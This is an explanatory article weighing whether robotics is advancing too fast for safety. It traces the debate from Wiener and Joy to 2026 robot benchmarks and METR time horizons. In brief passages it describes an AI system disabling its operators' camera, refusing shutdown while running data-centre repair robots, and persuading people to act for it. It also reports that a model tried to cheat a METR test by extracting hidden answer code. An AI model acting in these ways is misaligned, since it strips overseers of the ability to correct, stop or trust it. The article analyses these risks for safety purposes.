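# Is robotics advancing too fast for safety? The debate over pace and loss of control

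## The argument that robots are advancing too fast

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines able to sense their surroundings and act on them. For decades its main product was the factory arm, which repeats one motion behind a fence. More recently, engineers have begun using AI models to control robot bodies, which companies call physical AI or embodied AI. Some researchers fear that these machines will improve so quickly that people lose control of them before safety work catches up. Their critics reply that robots improve slowly, that quick progress in robots has little to do with control over AI, or that safety improves with use. The mathematician Norbert Wiener set out much of this dispute in 1960, before these machines existed.

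### Terms

An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts physically without a person steering it. A vacuum cleaner that maps a living room and avoids the stairs is a modest example, and a self-driving taxi is a more capable one. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's main association, uses a narrower definition that leaves out drones and autonomous cars. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers, uses that definition when counting machines. The exclusion suits sales statistics, but it would be odd in a discussion of control, since a drone that chooses its own target acts on the world at least as much as a welding arm does.

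Teleoperation is the remote control of a robot by a person, as when a child drives a radio-controlled car. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* explains that roboticists control mechanical arms this way, often through virtual-reality headsets, so that a computer can record good movements and learn from them. This makes videos of robots hard to interpret, because when a robot folds a towel on screen, a person off camera may be deciding how it moves.

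Engineers train a robot foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to control robots in many tasks. An older factory arm follows a program for a single task, such as one weld on a car door. Engineers hope the same foundation model could load a dishwasher and sort laundry, much as one chatbot can draft a letter and explain a recipe.

Safety work is the research, testing, design, standards and law intended to keep robots and AI from doing harm. It includes the stop button on a factory arm, the limit on how hard that arm may press against a worker's hand, and the court that decides who pays after an accident.

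Writers use "loss of control" for situations that differ greatly in severity. The worry about pace concerns the strict sense, used in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines the phrase more loosely, to include any case where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A delivery robot that keeps taking unexpected routes might already meet this looser definition, even though any passer-by could switch it off.

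People can lose control of AI systems passively or actively. In the passive case, they hand over important decisions because competitors do so or because they trust the system's answers. For example, a warehouse's managers might follow its scheduling system for so long that nobody could run the building without it. In the active case, the AI system evades human oversight or works against it, for instance by disabling the camera its operators use to watch it.

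### The four premises

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note inviting applications for funding to study the subject, contains most of the argument that robots are advancing too fast: robotics is moving quickly, its bottlenecks look solvable, and AI systems still need people to do physical work. The full argument, set out below, adds a claim about safety work.

1. The useful abilities of robots are growing quickly.
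2. The growth will last or speed up.
3. Capable robots weaken the hold that people have over AI systems.
4. Safety work takes longer than the growth leaves for it.

Therefore people have good reason for concern now.

The word "useful" in premise 1 matters. Clearing the table in a kitchen the robot has never entered counts for much more than a backflip on a stage, because it is the kind of ability that would let machines take over work from people.

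Premise 2 is a forecast, and it needs a mechanism to support it. VerWey describes the feedback loop that enthusiasts have in mind. Better AI models make robots more capable, and the prospect of sales attracts investment. That investment pays for making better hardware in larger quantities, and the robots then collect data that improve the models. He presents this as a promise that holds "in theory". The loop can stall at any step. For example, if customers find the robots disappointing, investors leave and the data stop coming.

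Premise 3 connects the argument about machinery to AI. According to the research note, physical harm today mostly requires people to carry it out, and the most dangerous actions require several people to agree. Robots would remove that need. They would also matter for upkeep, because an AI system that relies on people for power and repairs would undermine itself by turning on them, while one with enough machinery to maintain and multiply itself would not.

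According to Premise 4, safety work will take longer to be ready than robots will take to reach the level at which they matter for control. Fast progress alone does not establish this. If robots reached that level in ten years, safety work that needed five would still be ready in time, while even thirty years would be too short for work that needed forty. People usually support the premise by arguing that institutions are slow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best general-purpose AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. That comparison is about AI in general and may not apply to robots.

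The conclusion is deliberately modest, calling for concern rather than predicting disaster, so the premises need not be certain. As an invented example, someone might give premise 1 a 60 per cent chance of being true, and each later premise the same chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. That person should expect the argument to fail but might still want somebody to work on the problem.

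### Who rejects which premise

Those who doubt the speed, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reject premise 1 or premise 2. Brooks expects profitable humanoids (robots with a roughly human body plan) with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. VerWey leans the same way when he writes that the robotics revolution "has not arrived on time". A skeptic can deny that robots are improving quickly at all, or accept the recent improvement but expect batteries, motors and sensors to limit it, which VerWey thinks evolve far more slowly than software. The second position is harder to defend, since anyone who holds it has to say what will stop the growth and roughly when. Slower progress also only lengthens T<sub>r</sub>, which settles the argument if safety work can use the extra years.

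Other critics accept that robotics is advancing quickly but reject premise 3 because they see no link to loss of control. They see a capable robot as a better excavator, and excavators have never threatened anyone's authority. A less comforting reason to reject the premise is that if an AI system can persuade or pay people to act for it, it can already act in the physical world, and robots add little to the danger. The research note acknowledges in a footnote that AI systems have already convinced some people to act on their behalf. Someone who rejects the premise for this reason would focus less on robots and more on software.

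People who expect safety to develop through use dispute premise 4. They say robots will arrive in small numbers and cause small accidents, from which engineers, insurers and courts will learn. T<sub>s</sub> and T<sub>r</sub> are then no longer independent, because the spread of robots itself produces the safety work. This is a serious reply, and many familiar machines became safer this way. But it assumes that the harm in question gives warning on a small scale, which is true of robots toppling over but may not be true of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because rules made on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed.

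### Four harms that writers run together

The phrase "dangerous robots" covers at least four harms, and the pace of progress bears on each in its own way.

The clearest risk is accidental injury. A walking robot can lose its balance and fall on a bystander, and Scientific American illustrates the danger with Brooks's advice to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking machine. The number of injuries in a year is the number of robots near people multiplied by the average number of injuries each robot causes. Rapid sales put more robots near people, while better balance and perception reduce the injuries per robot. Faster technical progress could therefore reduce accidents, provided that companies do not sell the machines before making them steady.

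In cases of misuse, a person deliberately uses a robot to cause harm, and the robot does as instructed. The research note gives the example of a system capable of targeted attacks on world leaders, which would require far less than a robot army. The concern about speed is that a dangerous ability could become cheap enough for a small group to buy before police and engineers find a defence. One narrow advance might be enough, even if the rest of the field is advancing slowly.

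Robots could concentrate power even if none malfunctions or falls into criminal hands. A ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd could replace them with robots that cannot refuse. This harm depends on how far the leader in robotics is ahead of everyone else. If many states and companies gain the same ability within the same year, none gains much power over the others, so slow progress that stays with a single owner could be worse.

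In the case of loss of control, nobody is in charge. For example, an AI system might run the repair robots in its own data centre. Its operators decide to shut it down, but the system does not comply, and no technician works in the building any more to cut the power. Pace matters here because it affects the margin between T<sub>r</sub> and T<sub>s</sub>, and it matters more than in the other cases because people may not get a second attempt.

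*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and Barez, 2025) instead sorts the risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and also covers mass surveillance and economic disruption. These categories help legislators work out which laws apply. They are less helpful for judging pace, because a physical injury can come from a robot that stumbles, one used for assassination or one that nobody controls, and each leaves a different amount of time to respond.

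### Wiener and the speed of machines

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the widespread belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, so its makers can always step in and change its course. Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, thought this was false for machines that learn. He cited a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

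Wiener's main argument was that machines, within a limited range, act far faster than people. People may therefore understand what a machine did only long after it has finished, when criticism can no longer prevent anything. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall may hit it before the car can stop. Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines must develop in step ("pari passu") with their performance.

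He added that the power to intervene is not enough without information. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory can stop the line any day, but he goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped it six months before. Wiener concluded, in a sentence people still quote, that if we cannot interfere once the machine has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire.

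Most of this concerns how fast a machine operates, not how fast the technology improves. A fast-advancing industry could make slow-moving robots, and vice versa. Both speeds matter to the demand that understanding keep up with performance, an early form of premise 4. Wiener addressed the pace of science itself only at the end, where he rejected as naive the assumption that rushing ahead with new powers is always for the better.

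He also answered those who would rely on learning through use. He pointed out that engineers cannot train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it properly would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to use war games, and a machine trained to win on points might sacrifice national survival to do so.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who had written a famous checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. He insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This is an early rejection of premise 3. It does not fully answer Wiener's argument, because the bottle factory also has no will and ruins its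 owner by doing exactly what he asked. Samuel did not change his mind. In later comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed and contrasted it with later ones such as the 1960 paper. The two men were closer on who would be at fault. Asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might one day get the upper hand, Wiener said that the danger was real and came essentially from "intellectual laziness" in people.

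### Joy and the machines that copy themselves

Forty years later, in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped to design three microprocessors. Until the year before, he had expected chips to keep improving steadily only until about 2010. News of progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that the improvement could continue for another 30 years and produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. He thought it was only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that could make evolved copies of itself.

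Bill Joy feared robots that could copy themselves. He observed that a bomb explodes only once, while one robot can become many. He made the same point about engineered organisms and microscopic machines, and most of his detailed examples come from those two fields. He also warned that the last step to uncontrolled copying might be small and sudden, so that steady progress beforehand would give little notice of it.

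Joy rejected technical defences because he thought they could not be ready in time and would be at least as dangerous to build as the technologies they guarded against. This is a strong form of premise 4. He instead proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to give up certain lines of research, modelled on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that this would be far harder to verify in commercial fields than in military ones.

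Joy's essay covers every kind of harm except simple clumsiness. He most feared misuse, in which small groups would gain the means of mass destruction. He also quoted at length a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage describes two possible futures. One is a passive loss of control, in which society comes to depend so heavily on machines that it can no longer turn them off. The other is a concentration of power, in which a "tiny elite" controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else. Remedies for one could worsen the other, since strict central control of robots guards against drift but gives an elite the means to dominate everyone else.

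Joy himself reported one reply, from Danny Hillis, a builder of supercomputers, who told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was speaking of humans merging with machines, but the same idea underlies the rejection of premise 4. Brown and Duguid, who answered Joy in print, compared his forecast with those of the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected the apocalypse. The comparison is a reason to doubt confidently predicted dates, but a weaker reason to doubt that a technology is dangerous, since the nuclear weapons of that decade were real.

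### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading researchers to examine such fears. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the roboticists Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. They met at Asilomar in California in late February 2009, after months of discussion by email and telephone. One of their three subgroups was called "Pace, Concerns, Control".

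*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report, recorded overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. A subgroup of the panel suggested that scientists explain to the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were. The panel nonetheless saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise surprises.

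The panel was calm largely because it saw AI's progress as gradual. The chairs had chosen Asilomar partly for its symbolism, since biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. But the biologists had faced a sudden new power and had halted some experiments. The chairs wrote that AI had progressed gracefully and that its own scientists found the pace "somewhat disappointing". The chairs were mainly denying premise 1, which leaves open what the same researchers would have concluded about a field that moved quickly.

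According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the panel's researchers agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. They paid particular attention to what criminals could do with AI, and ranked misuse well above loss of control. Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces the study of that name back to the panel.

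In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides that looks back on the panel, Selman recalled a general sentiment in 2009 that the subject deserved careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machines had begun to see and hear, after more than fifty years in which robots "could not really see or hear anything". He found no agreement on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could confine their experiments to laboratories, whereas AI researchers who wanted to ban autonomous lethal drones would still have to allow the underlying technology, because self-driving cars need it too.

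## What robots can and cannot do in 2026

The argument's first premise is that robots' useful abilities are growing quickly. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres faster than any person ever has. Six months earlier, no robot had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish. To judge the premise against these facts, we need to separate four things people may mean when they call robots better.

### Four measures of progress

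The best demonstration is the hardest thing any robot has done at least once, usually on video. A team can make many attempts and publish only the one that worked, so this measure tends to rise fastest. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed without a person's help. Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Commercial use is work that customers pay for outside the laboratory.

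Suppose a robot folds a towel in its maker's laboratory after 29 failed attempts. If no robot had folded one before, this would be a new best demonstration, but the robot's reliability would be only about 3 per cent, and the test would not show whether it could fold a different towel in a different room.

Researchers have few yearly series for any of these measures except the first. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* gives part of the reason: each evaluation of a real robot tends to be extremely expensive. It favours tournaments such as the community-run RoboArena, which tests people's control software on real robots and ranks the entries. A ranking shows which of two models is better, but the better one may still fail most of the time. Much of the evidence on premise 1 therefore consists of one-time measurements, many of them made by companies on their own machines.

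### Epoch's 14 tasks

The broadest independent survey of robot capabilities comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks: five industrial, six household and three in navigation. They chose economically important tasks that use skills with other applications and that enough robots had attempted to allow a judgement. For each task, they reviewed demonstrations, papers, company figures and deployments to assess reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They judged whichever robot did the task best, whatever its shape, but excluded teleoperated and scripted machines, which make up the large majority of industrial robots in use today.

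They then assigned each task to one of five levels.

| Level | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
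| Validated in lab | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work, in a few places or under narrow conditions | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value | Picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |

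Half of the tasks, including furniture assembly, sit in the bottom two levels. In the closest demonstration to furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley positions planks of a single type while a person drives all the screws, and the last plank has special handles so that the robot can grip it. Robots had grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but only specialised appliances had made pasta or a salad.

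Robots can do parts of the tasks at the middle levels. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, has shown a robot loading a dishwasher, adding detergent and starting the cycle, though it avoids forks and knives. Physical Intelligence, a startup that builds robot foundation models, has shown a robot wiping counters and cleaning a greasy pan. No robot has combined these tasks to clean a whole kitchen.

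Vulcan, at the top of the table, is an Amazon warehouse arm that picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets. It works at close to human speed and calls a person when it cannot handle something. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such warehouse systems are over 99 per cent reliable, and possibly 99.9. But Vulcan hardly moves from its place, and people stay out of its work area. Families are unlikely to arrange their homes around a robot, as Amazon could with its warehouse.

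Robots' measured performance can vary widely within a single task, such as folding laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. Its robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, which is evidence that its skills transfer. DYNA Robotics has the best commercial record. Its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check, but the towels were uniform. Customers could not yet buy a robot that folded a family's mixed washing as reliably.

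Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but their slowness matters less because they can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, close to a full shift, while one working at a tenth does two. In a home, slowness may not matter to an owner who is out.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence for premise 1. Some of its ratings rest on videos that companies chose to publish, or on the inference that a product in use for years must be reliable. It also describes what robots could do only as of February 2026, so it doesn't measure how fast they were improving.

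### Why moving about is ahead of manipulation

All three navigation tasks had reached real use, but warehouse picking was the only one of the 11 object-handling tasks that had. Rivière and Denain attribute the gap mainly to tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves fewer contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world.

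Manipulating objects is hard partly because they change when a robot touches them. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to the same grip, and engineers have no general way to model all of them. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler because "the floor doesn't do anything". Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, told the newsletter that manipulation would unlock more than 90 per cent of the value in robotics. He sells manipulation software, so his figure may be too high, but most physical work consists of moving and altering things.

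Touch is another difficulty. Benjie Holson, a roboticist formerly at Google X and now at OpenAI, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that touch sensors are more expensive, more delicate and much less developed than cameras. Some companies instead mount a camera on the robot's wrist. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera records how the knife bends and the bread gives way, and the model estimates the force from the images. Holson had expected such tasks to need force sensors and was surprised at how well cameras alone worked.

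A harsh environment can be easier for a robot than a cluttered one. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter completed 72 flights on Mars, flying itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. But even the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery, and delivery robots serve small zones and occasionally get stuck in the road.

### The 100-metre race

Robots have made their most striking gains in running, where the fastest robot's speed over 100 metres more than doubled in a year. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in 2025, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds. At the 2026 Games, Tiangong Ultra ran 9.39 seconds, then 8.86, and won the final in 8.64, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds.

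The winning robots could do almost nothing but sprint. Scott Walter, a robotics analyst at an investment fund, explains in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) that their builders had saved weight by removing the hands, as well as joints from the arms, hips and ankles. The robots accelerated in a straight line and could stop only by crashing into a padded wall, where some threw off sparks and staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers. They could not enter the relay because they had no hands to hold the baton.

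This also limits what the race shows about hardware. The sprint time fell by more than half, but Walter attributes this mostly to mechanical optimisation for a single task. Stripping a machine down makes it faster without producing better motors for robots that need their hands. The faster time therefore need not contradict VerWey's view that motors and batteries evolve far more slowly than software.

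Rodney Brooks had warned about this kind of evidence in April, after a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record. According to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*, he said that people who see a robot do one thing well wrongly assume it has a human's general competence. A person who can run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds can surely also open a door, but the same can't be assumed of a robot.

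The less famous events at the Games are better evidence. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, points to the 25 with no counterpart in human athletics, including bricklaying, book sorting and picking up beans with tweezers. The robots did worse in these, and Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reports that they struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. Autonomy improved, however. People steered most of the robots by remote control in 2025, according to Open's *The Robot Olympics* (2026), whereas more than 40 per cent of the 2026 events required them to act on their own.

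### The Humanoid Olympics

The similarly named Humanoid Olympics is a list of challenges on Holson's blog. In September 2025 he set 15 manipulation tasks in five categories, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each. He wanted to draw attention away from dancing and towards chores, so the tasks included opening doors, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich and unlocking a door with a key. He expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half.

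About three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had completed ten of the tasks. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned its existing foundation model on recordings of teleoperated attempts, using less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The sock task took about eight hours of data, or 176 successful examples. Scientific American counts 11 tasks, presumably because it includes peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool. Holson's rules forbid tools for that task, and the company doesn't count it.

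These results are much better evidence of what the robots can do at their best than of how reliably they can do it. The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average, and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. They completed 72 per cent of the average task, so many failures came partway through. Physical Intelligence says that it did not use every available technique to raise the success rate, so 52 per cent is a fair measure of a quick effort rather than an upper limit. For comparison, the company fine-tuned a vision-language model with no earlier training on robots. That model never succeeded and completed 9 per cent of the average task, so the broad robot training clearly mattered.

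The robot's skills transferred even less well to new conditions. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make it fail. He nevertheless changed his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. That is a large revision from someone who designed the test to be hard, and it counts in favour of premise 1. He went no lower than six because he thinks reliability takes years to get right. He noted that Google's self-driving cars were on the road in 2009, but he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

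In January 2026, Holson published 15 harder tasks for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including catching a thrown egg, driving a nail flush with the wood, sorting a poker hand without showing it, and putting a cover on a duvet. Robots may take ten times as long as he did, which allows 46 minutes for the duvet. He also listed tasks from the first round that remained open, including hanging up a dress shirt and peeling an orange without a tool. In April, the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed to have peeled an orange by hand 35 per cent faster than Physical Intelligence had with a tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

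By early September, more than seven months after the second list appeared, Understanding AI had found nobody who claimed to have solved any of its tasks. That is twice as long as the first list lasted. This is only weak evidence that progress has slowed, because the new tasks were designed to be harder and companies seeking customers may see no point in teaching a robot to use a yo-yo.

### Why long tasks lag behind

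Most chores are a series of steps, and a robot can fail at any of them. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A 20-step task with a 95 per cent chance of success at each step therefore succeeds only 36 per cent of the time.

| Success at each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 61 steps |
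|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 36% | 4% |
| 99% | 82% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

The last column matches a real demonstration. In January 2026 Figure released a video of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes. The robot performed 61 separate movements without help, according to *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026). Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that it believes this was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously. One successful run doesn't show how reliable the robot is. Such a video would usually take one try with a robot that succeeds 94 per cent of the time, and about 25 tries with one that succeeds 4 per cent of the time.

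The table also shows how rapid progress on single skills can leave long tasks unsolved. If engineers raised the success rate of each step from 50 to 90 per cent, anyone testing the skills one at a time would see a great advance. Success on the 20-step task would rise from about one in a million to 12 per cent, which is still too low for a customer to accept. If the engineers then raised each step to 99 per cent, the whole task would succeed 82 per cent of the time. Someone who tested the robot only on complete chores would see years of failure followed by a sudden breakthrough, although the underlying skills had improved steadily.

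Failure at long tasks is therefore poor evidence that robots are improving slowly. A breakthrough may still be far off, though, because the last few percentage points of reliability may be the hardest to gain. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent means removing nine of every ten remaining failures, and these tend to occur in rare situations that engineers have trouble collecting data on. Holson estimates that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data as the one before.

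The calculation underestimates the success rate of robots that notice their mistakes. If a robot can detect a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and it completes the 20-step task 95 per cent of the time. A robot can pick up a dropped towel and try again, but retrying can't fix a broken egg or a burnt sauce, which is one reason Rivière and Denain consider cooking especially hard.

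Longer tasks also require memory. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes of its own work by compressing what the robot has seen into text. Rebuilding an engine takes hours. Gervet thinks robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave the planning to general AI models. Planning may be harder to separate from the physical work than he hopes, since a worker who finds a rusted bolt halfway through a repair often has to change the plan.

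### Transfer to new places and objects

In September 2026 Figure published the most direct test so far of a humanoid in unfamiliar houses. It had robots running its Helix 2.5 model tidy living rooms, fold towels and put them away, and make beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes. Figure had trained the robots for these chores elsewhere, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that Figure used no data from these homes and did not adapt the model between them. The robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials.

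A version without the initial training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour had a 9 per cent success rate. If each chore had 20 steps, a number chosen only for illustration, the two results would correspond to about 97 and 89 per cent success per step, so an improvement of eight points per step would produce a sixfold improvement in completed chores. The comparison is between two training methods used at the same time, so it does not measure progress from year to year.

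Figure chose the chores and reported the results itself, without independent review. The test still supports premise 1 better than a race does, because the company counted complete tasks and published the failures. An earlier video in Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* showed two humanoids tidying a bedroom in two minutes, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed in someone else's bedroom.

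Other results are much worse. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a finding from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, that robots fail at roughly 88 per cent of household tasks. The difference between that number, from April, and Figure's, from September, is little evidence of rapid progress because they come from different tests.

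Robots appear to be improving faster at working in new rooms than at handling new kinds of object. In March the startup Generalist showed a robot packing a phone into its box in an exhibition hall where it had not been trained, and several roboticists named this the most impressive demonstration at the event. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that a changed background is basically no longer a problem for the company. He was less sure that a robot trained to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip could do the same with a backpack that had buckles. Generalist and another startup, Skild AI, have since claimed that their models can learn a new task from a single demonstration.

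Poor transfer costs money even where a robot already works. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse that the newsletter's reporter visited in May, a robot made by Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box from the shelf to a chute. Whenever the warehouse stocked a new product, Galbot had to train the robot on it, though the company said this took only five minutes. Robots of this kind suit a fairly narrow range of jobs, which vary too much for conventional automation but not too much for current AI.

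### Robots in paid work and in homes

Commercial use is the weakest evidence for premise 1, at least for humanoids. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis by Nexithon Technologies on an investment site, reports that Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the field, took in $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. A customer had confirmed only one of its deployments. The analysis also quotes Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot, who estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Buyers had wanted most of the others for entertainment.

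Robots are doing real but limited work in factory pilots. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robot repeated this one job behind extra safety barriers, placing about 72 parts an hour.

Other kinds of robots are much more widely deployed than humanoids. Rivière and Denain note that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving haulage trucks in mines, and Waymo runs robotaxis in 11 cities. Judging the pace of robotics by humanoids alone therefore underestimates how much autonomous machinery is already in use.

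When a company calls a robot autonomous, a person may still be doing part of the job. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), Physical Intelligence said in February 2026 that its model had run a laundry robot at a commercial cleaner's autonomously 92 per cent of the time. If a person controlled the robot for the other 8 per cent, that would be about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift. The business would still need that person, but one person could perhaps look after ten such robots, which would save a good deal of labour.

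Home robots will depend on people even more at first. The company 1X has taken orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid weighing 30 kilograms, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and has promised the first American deliveries for 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, the first owners will get a robot that can do only basic chores by itself and is blocked from cooking. For anything else, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who controls the robot remotely using a headset and its cameras. Lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. It is not yet clear how much of the housework these employees will do. Understanding AI expects the first home deployments by any company to be small, and some to rely heavily on teleoperation.

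In one early press test of NEO, a person controlled every movement through a headset. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. The robot's body and the headset controls therefore limited its performance, not poor AI. A better model would have helped only if it could control that body more skilfully than a person can.

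## Whether the speed of AI progress carries over to robots

People who accept premise 2, that the growth in robots' abilities will continue or speed up, often cite the progress of AI models. These models have improved very quickly at computer tasks, and engineers now use similar ones to control robots. Whether robots will improve as quickly depends on how much of the models' ability carries over to them and how much they still have to learn from the physical world.

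### The pace of AI on computers

The usual measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons at an 80 per cent success rate were about a fifth as long but followed a similar trend.

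The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) retested 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Combining these with older results, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold in a year, respectively.

The longest time horizons are the least reliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the rest. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running tracker, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts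 to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

That update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

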